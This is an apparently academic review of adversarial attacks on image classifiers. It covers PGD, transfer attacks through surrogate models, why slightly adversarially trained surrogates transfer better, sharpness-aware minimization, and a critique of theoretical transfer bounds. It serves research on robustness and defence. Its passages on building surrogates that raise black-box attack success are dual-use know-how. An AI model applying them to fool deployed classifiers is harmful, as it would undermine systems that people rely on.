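# Adversarial training with small perturbation budgets, as a defence and as a source of surrogate models

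## Transfer attacks, surrogate models and adversarial training

Adversarial training fits a classifier to inputs deliberately altered to raise its error. Its inventors meant it as a defence: a model trained this way is harder to fool with altered images, though usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones. Most work on the method uses alterations about as large as an attacker would use. With far smaller ones, the model keeps most of its accuracy but gains only a little protection. Such models are also useful to attackers who cannot see the inner workings of the model they want to fool. These attackers can prepare altered images on a different model, called a surrogate, and a slightly hardened model is often a better surrogate than an ordinary one.

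### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that for every image they tried, they could find a nearly invisible change that made a neural network misclassify it. They called the altered image an adversarial example, a term that now means an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the changes averaged 0.0065 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas noise of size 1, which made the digits hard for a person to read, left it at 51%.

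*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traces adversarial examples to the way small changes add up in a linear model. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the $n$ values in an image. If every value changes by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. This increase grows with the size of the image, even though each value still changes by only $\epsilon$. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so its effects mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

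To attack a deep network one needs the direction that each value should move in. The loss supplies it: this is the number that training drives down, and it is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image states, for every colour value, which way and how fast a change would raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step along the sign of this gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for many small steps instead, an attack known as projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It descends on the negative of the loss, so in effect it climbs.) It runs as follows:

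1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the permitted distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If the result lies outside the permitted distance, replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. Go back to step 2, a set number of times.

In symbols, with weights $\theta$, correct label $y$, step size $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ for the projection in step 4,

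$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is the main reason for treating PGD as a reasonable approximation of the worst case, at least among gradient-based attacks.

### From a known model to an unknown one

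PGD uses the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which the owner of a commercial system does not release. But Szegedy and colleagues had also found that an adversarial example made on one network often fools another, even one with a different number of layers or one trained on a separate half of the data. An attacker can therefore run PGD on a surrogate model, whose weights are known, and try the results on the target model, which is not used to make them. (Some papers call the two the source and the destination, or the surrogate and the victim.) The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target.

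An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label and succeeds if the target model gives any wrong one, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen label and succeeds only if the model gives that label. Targeted attacks are much harder. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made untargeted examples on each of five classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tried them on the other four. The target models classified only between 5% and 39% of the images correctly, so most examples transferred. Targeted examples from a single surrogate almost never produced their chosen label on another model. The untargeted perturbations were also large, with a root-mean-square size of around 23 grey levels. When Liu and colleagues kept them below 2 levels, the examples still fooled the surrogate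 but transferred poorly. Transfer attacks therefore need larger perturbations, and researchers in this field set high limits to allow for them.

The customary limit today is 16/255, which means no colour value may change by more than 16 grey levels. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to benchmark over a hundred attacks, with ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks and 300 steps for targeted ones. Under those settings, the plain iterated sign attack on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fools ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images. It fools VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 36.5%, and the vision transformer ViT, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. A single large step does better on both targets (54.6% and 11.9%) but fools ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images. The higher rates on the targets may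 partly reflect the size of the change, since one full step moves nearly every value by the whole 16 levels. But repeated steps also seem to exploit quirks of the surrogate that the targets do not share. Attackers can counter this by refining the attack, for example by adding momentum to the steps, which raises the rate on VGG-16 to 57.9%. They can also keep the same attack and look for a surrogate with fewer quirks.

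Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers count successes differently. Liu and colleagues used only images that all their models classified correctly. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, kept images that the target misclassified even before the attack, which inflates success rates against weak targets. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, define a transfer more strictly, requiring both models to classify the original image correctly and the altered one incorrectly.

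### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, each update runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then takes one normal training step on the results with their original labels. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such a step reduces the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth enough and the attack finds the true maximum. Neural networks don't meet either condition exactly, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the worst-case loss fall steadily.

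The limit $\epsilon$ is the training budget. The attack budget is the largest perturbation allowed when someone later attacks the model. The two can differ, but in defence work they are usually equal. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 images in ten classes, with a budget of 8 grey levels per value and seven PGD steps of 2 levels. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed images, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same network under standard training. Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under a stated direct attack, was 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD with the same budget.

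Early results hinted that adversarially trained models make good surrogates. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on their adversarially trained digit classifier gave the ordinary classifier an error rate of 40.9%, while examples made on the ordinary classifier gave the adversarially trained one an error rate of 19.6%. This comparison mixes the quality of the surrogate with the robustness of the target, since the ordinary classifier is also easier to fool. Mądry and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking a single target, the CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, with images made on two other copies of the network. Images from a copy with standard training lowered the target's accuracy to 86.0%, and images from an adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. However, the target was also adversarially trained with the same large budget, so the result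 might only mean that similar models share weaknesses.

### The same problem over the weights

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, has the same nested form, but its inner maximisation moves the weights and leaves the images alone. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed it to raise accuracy on new data, with no attacker in mind. Writing $L(\theta)$ for the loss on the training images, and leaving out a routine penalty on large weights, the objective is

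$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|v\|_2\le \rho} L(\theta+v).$$

Foret and colleagues define sharpness as the gap between this worst nearby loss and the loss at $\theta$ itself. They solve the inner problem with one step. First compute the gradient with respect to the weights and rescale it to length $\rho$; then compute a second gradient at the displaced weights; finally, return to the original weights and update them with that second gradient:

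$$\hat v = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|_2}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta+\hat v),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. An update thus costs two gradient computations, where adversarial training with seven PGD steps costs eight. Foret and colleagues found $\rho = 0.05$ a solid default. That figure measures a distance between weights, so it has nothing to do with a training budget of 0.05 on pixels. SAM also differs from adversarial training in what it does to clean accuracy, which goes up: in their best setting for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the error fell from 2.2% to 1.6%.

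In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) argue that the likeness between sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and adversarial training is more than formal. They illustrate this with a single linear layer whose output is $Wx$. Perturbing the input by $\delta$ adds $W\delta$ to that output, and perturbing the weights by $V$ adds $Vx$. The layers above receive only the shifted output, so a network trained to tolerate one kind of perturbation should also tolerate the other to some extent. This is more an intuition than a proof, because SAM uses one perturbation of the weights for a whole batch of images, while an attacker can tailor a new $\delta$ to each image.

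Input smoothness describes how little the loss gradient changes as the input changes, with the weights held fixed. The usual measure is the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and a smaller value means a smoother loss. Weight flatness describes how little the loss rises as the weights change, with the images held fixed. Its opposite is sharpness.

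A smooth model is not necessarily robust. A linear score is perfectly smooth, because its gradient is the same everywhere, but by Goodfellow and colleagues' argument it can be very easy to attack. A surrogate's usefulness depends on whether the direction that PGD finds near the original image still works further out, and whether it also works against the target. Gradient similarity, the cosine between the two models' input gradients, is relevant to the second condition.

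### Robust and non-robust features

A different way to think about transfer starts from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if it remains so after an adversary has done its worst to every image within the permitted distance, that is, if

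$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but stops being useful when an adversary can perturb the input by up to $\epsilon$. The same feature can therefore be robust at a small $\epsilon$ and non-robust at a larger one.

Zhang, He and colleagues use a toy case in which one robust feature matches the label most of the time, and many weak features are each shifted slightly towards the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. If there are a thousand weak features and the shift is 0.1, each alone is right about 54% of the time, but their sum is right more than 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will tend to use them. An attacker who moves each weak feature by 0.2 against the label makes the sum wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

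To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered CIFAR-10 training images so that a standard classifier gave each a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the images to match. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. A new classifier trained only on this set scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test images when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. Chance would give 10%. The lower figure is the stronger evidence, because in that version the visible object consistently points to the wrong label, so whatever the classifier learned about the right one must have come from the faint perturbations. On this account, adversarial examples transfer because models that learn from similar data pick up similar non-robust features, so the same perturbation can fool them all. Consistent with this, among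 five architectures, those that learned more from altered images made on a ResNet-50 were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

Others have disputed what non-robust features are. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many may be small, highly predictive parts of robust features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues also concede that some adversarial examples may not use non-robust features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Such bugs should not transfer, so an attack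 built on a surrogate with fewer of them should waste less of its perturbation.

### How small is a small budget?

Training budgets and attack budgets often come in different units. An attack budget such as 16/255 is an L∞ limit, which caps the change to each value. The training budgets of interest here are L2 limits, which cap the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an image has $n$ values on a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 change of $\epsilon$ is a root-mean-square change of $255\,\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$ grey levels. An L∞ limit of $c$ permits an L2 change of up to $c\sqrt{n}$.

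A 224 by 224 colour image, the usual input size for ImageNet models, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the image, therefore changes each value by 0.1/388 × 255, or about 0.07 of a grey level. An attack that can change each value by up to 16/255 can reach an L2 size of 0.0627 × 388, or 24.3, which is roughly 240 times the L2 budget. A 32 by 32 colour image has only 3,072 values, with a square root of about 55.4, so the same L2 budget allows seven times as much change per value, and the gap between the two budgets is narrower.

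| | 224 × 224 colour image | 32 × 32 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 150,528 | 3,072 |
| L2 budget of 0.1, in grey levels (root mean square) | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| L2 budget of 1, in grey levels (root mean square) | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| Largest L2 size of a 4/255 attack | 6.1 | 0.87 |
| Largest L2 size of an 8/255 attack | 12.2 | 1.7 |
| Largest L2 size of a 16/255 attack | 24.3 | 3.5 |
| 16/255 attack relative to an L2 budget of 0.1 | about 240 times | about 35 times |

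The grey-level figures for L2 budgets are averages, so a budget of 0.1 could go entirely into one colour value and move it by 25 grey levels. The L2 distance of 24.3 is a maximum, which an attack reaches only if it moves every value by the full 16 grey levels. Small-budget adversarial training on ImageNet means L2 budgets of roughly 0.01 to 1. The strongly defended ImageNet models that Springer and colleagues attacked had a training budget of 3, or an average of about 2 grey levels per colour value.

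Springer and colleagues found that attacks of 16/255 transfer markedly better from a ResNet-50 surrogate when it is adversarially trained with a small budget, equivalent to an average change of the order of 0.07 grey levels. Saving the image as an ordinary file would round most of such a change away. Transfer falls off at larger training budgets. These results raise the question of why training against such small changes affects attacks that make much larger ones.

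This seems strange partly because the change is measured per pixel. For a linear score, an L2 change of 0.1 in the worst direction changes the score by 0.1 times the length of the weight vector, however many pixels share it, so a change too small to store in an image file can still affect a model. The factor of 240 is harder to explain, because the surrogate was not trained on anything like the perturbations that the attacker will build on it, and it cannot withstand them. Small-budget training must therefore change the model far beyond the tiny neighbourhoods it trains on.

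## Theory: what small training budgets do to the loss, and when attacks should transfer

The training budget $\epsilon$ affects adversarial training only through the inner maximisation, so the natural way to study the effect of a small budget is to expand that maximum in powers of $\epsilon$.

### The adversarial loss at a small budget

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and $H$ for the input Hessian. For a perturbation $\delta$, Taylor's theorem gives

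$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \dots$$

Among perturbations of L2 length at most $\epsilon$, the one parallel to $g$ makes the first-order term largest, at $\epsilon\|g\|$. The second-order term can reach at most $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$ (assumed positive). Up to second order, then,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\lesssim\; L(x) + \epsilon\|g\|_2 + \tfrac12\epsilon^2\lambda.$$

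The right-hand side overstates the maximum somewhat if the steepest and most curved directions differ. Adversarial training thus penalises steep gradients in proportion to the budget and curvature in proportion to the budget's square. The two penalties are equal at $\epsilon = 2\|g\|/\lambda$, and below that budget the gradient penalty is larger.

An example with numbers shows where this crossover might lie. Consider a two-class model that gives the correct label a probability $p$ of 0.99, so that its score $m$, the log-odds of the correct label, is 4.6. Suppose the score is linear in the image and falls by $s = 20$ per unit of L2 distance in the worst direction. A perturbation of length 0.23 then brings the probability down to one half. The slope of 20 is an assumption made for illustration. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and differentiating it gives

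$$\|g\| = (1-p)\,s = 0.2, \qquad \lambda = p(1-p)\,s^2 = 3.96.$$

Because the score is linear, the exact answer is available too: the worst perturbation lowers the score by $20\epsilon$.

| Training budget (L2) | First-order term | Second-order term | Sum | Exact rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.062 |
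| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 | 15.4 |

At a budget of 0.01 the gradient term is ten times the curvature term. The two are equal at 0.1, where their sum misses about a third of the true increase, and at 0.5 the expansion is off by a factor of nine. In this model the crossover is at $2/(ps)$, so a slope of 10 would move it to 0.2 and a slope of 40 to 0.05. The range of small budgets on ImageNet, roughly 0.01 to 1, may therefore include the point where the curvature term overtakes the gradient term as the better description of adversarial training, and both descriptions may fail at the upper end of the range.

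### Are training images minima of the loss?

Zhang and colleagues use the same expansion but keep only the curvature term. They assume that each training image is a local minimum of the loss, viewed as a function of the image. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the first-order term vanishes, and adversarial training becomes a penalty on curvature alone, with weight $\tfrac12\epsilon^2$. They conclude from this that larger budgets produce smoother models.

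The assumption has some support. Their CIFAR-10 networks reach 100% accuracy on the training set, with or without small-budget adversarial training. Cross-entropy loss cannot go below zero, and a network that is almost certain of the right label already has a loss close to zero, so the gradient must be small.

But the curvature is then small as well. If the model in the example becomes more confident, with $p$ rising from 0.99 to 0.9999, the gradient norm falls from 0.2 to 0.002 and the curvature from 3.96 to 0.04. Both shrink a hundredfold and the crossover stays at 0.1, so confidence alone is no reason to drop the first-order term. In real networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, the scores are linear in the image within small regions. Inside each region the formulas above hold, in a version for many classes. The bends between regions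 add curvature that the formulas miss, so the crossover in a real network could come earlier.

The assumption, if it holds exactly, also conflicts with the second half of the analysis. There, Zhang and colleagues measure the cosine between two models' input gradients at ordinary images, and the bound they use divides by the length of those gradients. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so the cosine is undefined and the division fails. The assumption is therefore at best an approximation for training images, and attackers usually work on other images.

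Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, had earlier kept the first-order term and dropped the second. They considered training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, and showed that for small enough $\epsilon$ this amounts to minimising

$$L(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*.$$

The star marks the dual norm, which is L2 for an L2 budget and the sum of absolute values for an L∞ budget. Training on attacked images alone doubles the weight to $\epsilon$. They then tested the equivalence by training many copies of one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, some with an explicit penalty on the gradient, some on single-step attacks and some on seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. Plotted against strength, the methods' curves for gradient norm, vulnerability and accuracy nearly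 coincided, as they should if curvature matters little. The average gradient norm predicted a network's vulnerability almost regardless of how it had been trained. The attacks used to measure vulnerability allowed a change of 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 grey levels, which on a CIFAR-10 image is an L2 distance of at most 0.28.

This is good evidence that gradients dominate at budgets of this order, at least on small images and a plain network. It also bears on the local-minimum assumption. As training went on, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw gradient norms fall on the training images and rise on the test images. Consistent with that assumption, the loss became flatter around the training images, but it became steeper around the kind of images an attacker is likely to use.

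There is evidence that curvature matters at larger budgets. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training sharply lowers the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, making the network behave much more like a linear function. They then trained networks by penalising curvature directly, without adversarial examples, and these were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. This fits the expansion, in which the second-order term becomes larger than the first-order term as the budget grows.

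Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that small budgets make models smoother can hold even if its premise is false. In the linear-score example, the gradient norm is proportional to the slope $s$ and the curvature to $s^2$, so a training method that halved the slope by penalising only the gradient would cut the curvature to a quarter at the same confidence. Zhang and colleagues measured a steep fall in curvature at small budgets, but penalising either the gradient or the curvature would produce such a fall, so their measurements cannot be used to determine which penalty caused it.

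The effect of an L2 budget on a linear score does not depend on how many pixels share the change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved a similar result for a wide class of deep networks with the random weights used at the start of training, where the L2 norm of each output score's gradient does not depend on the number of pixels. The theorem does not cover residual networks such as ResNet-50. In experiments on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to up to 256 by 256 pixels, the gradients of trained networks followed the predicted scaling with image size until the regularisation became strong.

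### What a linear approximation predicts about transfer

So far only one model has been in play. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, applied the first-order expansion to two. Let $F$ be the surrogate, $G$ the target, $\ell_F$ and $\ell_G$ their losses, and $r$ the attack budget in L2. If both losses are linear over the length of the attack, the attacker's best perturbation is $r$ times the unit vector along the surrogate's gradient. Its effect on the target's loss is

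$$\Delta \ell_G = r\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G\|\,\cos\left(\nabla_x \ell_F,\, \nabla_x \ell_G\right).$$

An attacker who knew the target's weights would achieve $r\|\nabla_x\ell_G\|$. The cosine is thus the fraction of a direct attack's power that survives the transfer. It is the quantity called gradient similarity here, and formally

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F(x,y)\|_2\,\|\nabla_x \ell_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

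The result does not depend on the length of the surrogate's gradient. A small training budget first shrinks that gradient, which makes the surrogate harder to attack but does not by itself change the attack's effect on the target. Any benefit to transfer must come from a change in the gradient's direction or in how far the linear approximation holds.

Demontis and colleagues put the second possibility in terms of model complexity, meaning a model's capacity to fit its training data. Within one learning algorithm, stronger regularisation lowers it. A complex model has an irregular loss, and an attack on it can stop at a nearby local maximum that another model does not share. They measured this irregularity as the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the surrogate is retrained on fresh samples of data:

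$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\ell_F(x,y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[\ell_F(x,y)\right]^2,$$

where $D$ ranges over training sets.

The main experiment used handwritten eights and nines. It compared strongly and weakly regularised versions of several classifiers, including support vector machines, logistic regression and a small neural network, with surrogates trained on 5,900 images and targets on a different 5,900. Attacks from the strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, even when those surrogates had only a fifth of the data. The difference was statistically significant in binomial tests for each learning algorithm. Adversarial examples made on these surrogates also needed larger perturbations, because the surrogates had no weak spots close to the original image. A second experiment, on detecting malicious Android apps, gave similar results. In both experiments,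 gradient similarity correlated with the similarity between perturbations made on the surrogate and on the target.

If a larger training budget amounts to stronger regularisation, as the gradient-penalty analysis implies, these results predict that transfer improves as the budget grows. This matches the rise that Springer and colleagues found, but not the fall at larger budgets. Two differences between the studies could explain the fall. First, Demontis and colleagues used far simpler models and ordinary regularisers such as weight decay. Second, their simpler surrogates had gradients that were, on average, better aligned with the targets' gradients, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that alignment declines as the adversarial training budget rises.

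### A lower bound on transfer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, tried to derive guarantees about transfer from smoothness and alignment. As a defence, they wanted ensembles of models that do not share weaknesses, so that an attack on one model fails on the others.

They define smoothness globally. A model is $\beta$-smooth if

$$\|\nabla_x \ell(x_1,y) - \nabla_x \ell(x_2,y)\|_2 \le \beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2$$

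for every pair of images and every label, so a smaller $\beta$ means a smoother model and $\beta=0$ a linear loss. Zhang and colleagues replace this with a local measure, using the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, written $\sigma(\cdot)$:

$$\sigma_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sigma\left(\nabla_x^2 \ell_F(x,y)\right)\right], \qquad \overline\sigma_F = \sup_{(x,y)}\sigma\left(\nabla_x^2 \ell_F(x,y)\right).$$

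Their version of the bound uses the supremum $\overline\sigma_F$ over the data distribution, whereas a sample of images only lets one estimate the average $\sigma_F$.

Transfer here has the same strict sense as in Zhang and colleagues' work. Suppose the attack fails on the surrogate with probability at most $\alpha$, and let $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ be the models' error rates on clean images. For untargeted attacks, the appendix of *TRS* gives the bound

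$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{r(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{r - c_G} - \frac{r(1-\alpha)}{r-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}.$$

Here $\underline S$ is the lowest gradient similarity over all images and labels, and the constants $c_F$ and $c_G$ contain the smoothness:

$$c_F = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_F(x+\delta,y') - \ell_F(x,y) - \beta r^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\|_2},$$

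$$c_G = \max_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_G(x+\delta,y') - \ell_G(x,y) + \beta r^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\|_2}.$$

Zhang and colleagues' proof leads to the same expression, with $\overline\sigma_F$ in place of $\beta$ in the first constant and $\overline\sigma_G$ in the second.

The constants look opaque but have a simple reading, which comes out of the proof:

1. A transfer can fail in four ways: either model may misclassify the clean image, the attack may fail on the surrogate, or the target may still classify the attacked image correctly. The probability of success is at least one minus the sum of the four.
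2. Taylor's theorem, with $\beta r^2/2$ as an allowance for curvature, converts statements about labels into statements about distance. If the attack fools the surrogate, the perturbation must have moved at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient. If the target survives, the perturbation must have moved less than $c_G$ along the target's gradient.
3. Two unit vectors with cosine $S$ are a distance $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart. A perturbation of length $r$ that moves some distance along the first therefore moves at least that distance minus $r\sqrt{2-2S}$ along the second.
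4. Markov's inequality turns the average movement along the target's gradient into a limit on how often the target survives.

Four of the terms depend on the surrogate, and an attacker who chooses its training can affect all of them. The first is the attack's success rate on the surrogate itself, $1-\alpha$, which is hardly a constraint for small-budget models because large attacks still defeat them easily. The second is the surrogate's error rate $\eta_F$, which counts against transfer one for one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, small-budget adversarial training barely changes this error rate. One CIFAR-10 surrogate had a clean accuracy of 94.3% after this training and 94.4% after standard training.

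Gradient similarity is the only term that involves both models, and raising it always raises the bound. The attacker cannot measure it without access to the target, but can estimate it by using other models in the target's place.

Greater smoothness means a smaller curvature allowance, which raises $c_F$ and therefore the bound. But adversarial training also shortens the gradient, whose length is in the denominator of $c_F$. When curvature makes the numerator negative, a shorter gradient makes $c_F$ more negative, so the important quantity is the ratio of curvature to gradient length. In the linear-score example this ratio is $ps$, and halving the slope halves it. Small-budget training should therefore help on balance, though by less than measuring curvature alone would suggest.

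### Smoothness can also reduce transfer

Yang and colleagues proved an upper bound as well. With $B$ as a limit on the length of both models' gradients, $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ as their average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ as the smallest loss that either model assigns to a wrong label on a clean image, and $\overline S$ as the highest gradient similarity,

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - rB\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline S)/2}\right) - \beta r^2},$$

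provided the denominator is positive. Here a smaller $\beta$ lowers the bound. Smoothness thus raises the floor on transfer and lowers the ceiling, which ties the transfer rate more closely to gradient similarity.

Two decision boundaries can lie close together almost everywhere and still have perpendicular gradients if each has its own fine wiggles. An attack large enough to cross one boundary will also cross the other, whatever the cosine similarity between their gradients at the starting image. Smooth boundaries lack these wiggles, so their gradients indicate where the boundaries lie.

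An experiment by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 ensembles supports this. They trained one ensemble whose members had to have dissimilar gradients, and another whose members also had to be smooth. A direct 50-step PGD attack that could change each input value by at most 0.01 reduced the first ensemble's accuracy to 0% and the second's to 50.5%. The attack targeted each ensemble as a whole, so it tests transfer between members only indirectly. Smoothness also makes each member harder to attack, so the difference in accuracy may not be due only to reduced transfer.

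Attackers and defenders can therefore draw opposite recommendations about gradient similarity from the same theory. Both want smooth models, but a defender wants models with dissimilar gradients, while an attacker wants a surrogate whose gradients are similar to the target's. Small-budget adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother but loses some of that similarity.

### The bounds with realistic numbers

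Whether the lower bound amounts to more than a list of relevant factors depends on its value for real models. Collecting terms makes this easier to judge:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge \frac{(1-\alpha)\left(c_F - c_G - r\sqrt{2-2\underline S}\right) - 2\alpha r}{r-c_G} - (\eta_F+\eta_G).$$

Step 4 requires a positive denominator. The bound is then positive only if $c_F > c_G + r\sqrt{2-2\underline S}$.

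Suppose first that the surrogate and the target are the same model, that it makes no errors on clean images and that the attack always works. The probability of transfer is then 1, and so is the cosine. But $c_F$ is a minimum over images with the curvature allowance subtracted, and $c_G$ is a maximum over the same images with the allowance added, so $c_F$ cannot exceed $c_G$ and the bound on the probability is at most zero.

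A realistic average cosine for two separately trained networks is 0.14, which makes the square root $\sqrt{1.72}$, or 1.31. (The theorem uses the lowest cosine over all images, which must be lower.) No attack of length $r$ can move further than $r$ along the surrogate's gradient, so $c_F$ is at most $r$. The constant $c_G$ is positive whenever the curvature allowance exceeds the target's loss on at least one clean image. At attack budgets above 1, this requires very little curvature. Even with a perfect attack and perfect clean accuracy, the bound is therefore at most $1 - 1.31 = -0.31$. Probabilities are never negative, so the theorem gives no information here. Under these conditions, the bound could be positive only if the cosine were above 0.5 for every image.

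The curvature terms make matters worse. If we ignore the small loss terms, $c_G$ is less than $r$ only if $r$ is below $2\|\nabla_x\ell_G\|/\beta$ at every image. This is the same crossover between gradient and curvature as in the expansion of the adversarial loss. In the earlier example it is at 0.1, while a 16/255 attack on a 224 by 224 image can have an L2 length of 24.3. Yang and colleagues justify treating $c_G$ as small by assuming that $\beta$ is small and the gradient relatively large. That may be fair for the ensembles they trained to be smooth, but it is doubtful for the typical target of a transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues made the opposite assumption to remove the gradient from the adversarial loss.

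The local version of the bound has another gap. Taylor's theorem requires the curvature at some point on the path from the clean image to the attacked one, but Zhang and colleagues take the supremum only over the data distribution, which need not include that point. In the example, the curvature rises from 3.96 at the clean image, where the model is 99% sure, to 100 at the point where it is undecided. ReLU networks add another complication. Their gradients jump at the boundaries between linear regions, so strictly speaking they have no finite $\beta$, and a Hessian computed at a single point misses the jumps.

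The upper bound is no more useful. With the example's largest possible gradient (20) and curvature (100), its denominator is positive only for attacks shorter than about 0.1. Yang and colleagues also give a guarantee that doesn't use gradients, for attacks that barely change the overall distribution of images. If two models have error rates of at most $\eta$, and the attack moves the distribution by a total variation distance of $\rho$ (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images), the attack fools the target with probability at least $1-\alpha-2\eta-\rho$. But a successful attack moves the distribution a long way. The surrogate misclassifies at most $\eta$ of clean images and at least $1-\alpha$ of attacked ones, so if the perturbation doesn't change the true labels, $\rho$ is at least $1-\alpha-\eta$, and the guaranteed probability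 is $-\eta$ or less.

Much of the slack in the main bound comes from step 3, which allows for the worst perturbation compatible with the cosine. An attack that goes straight along the surrogate's gradient moves $0.14r$ along the target's gradient, as in Demontis and colleagues' formula, but step 3 guarantees only $-0.31r$, which is movement in the wrong direction. A random direction in a 224 by 224 colour image typically has a cosine of about 1/388 with any given gradient, so the surrogate's gradient, with a cosine of 0.14, is more than fifty times as useful to the attacker as noise.

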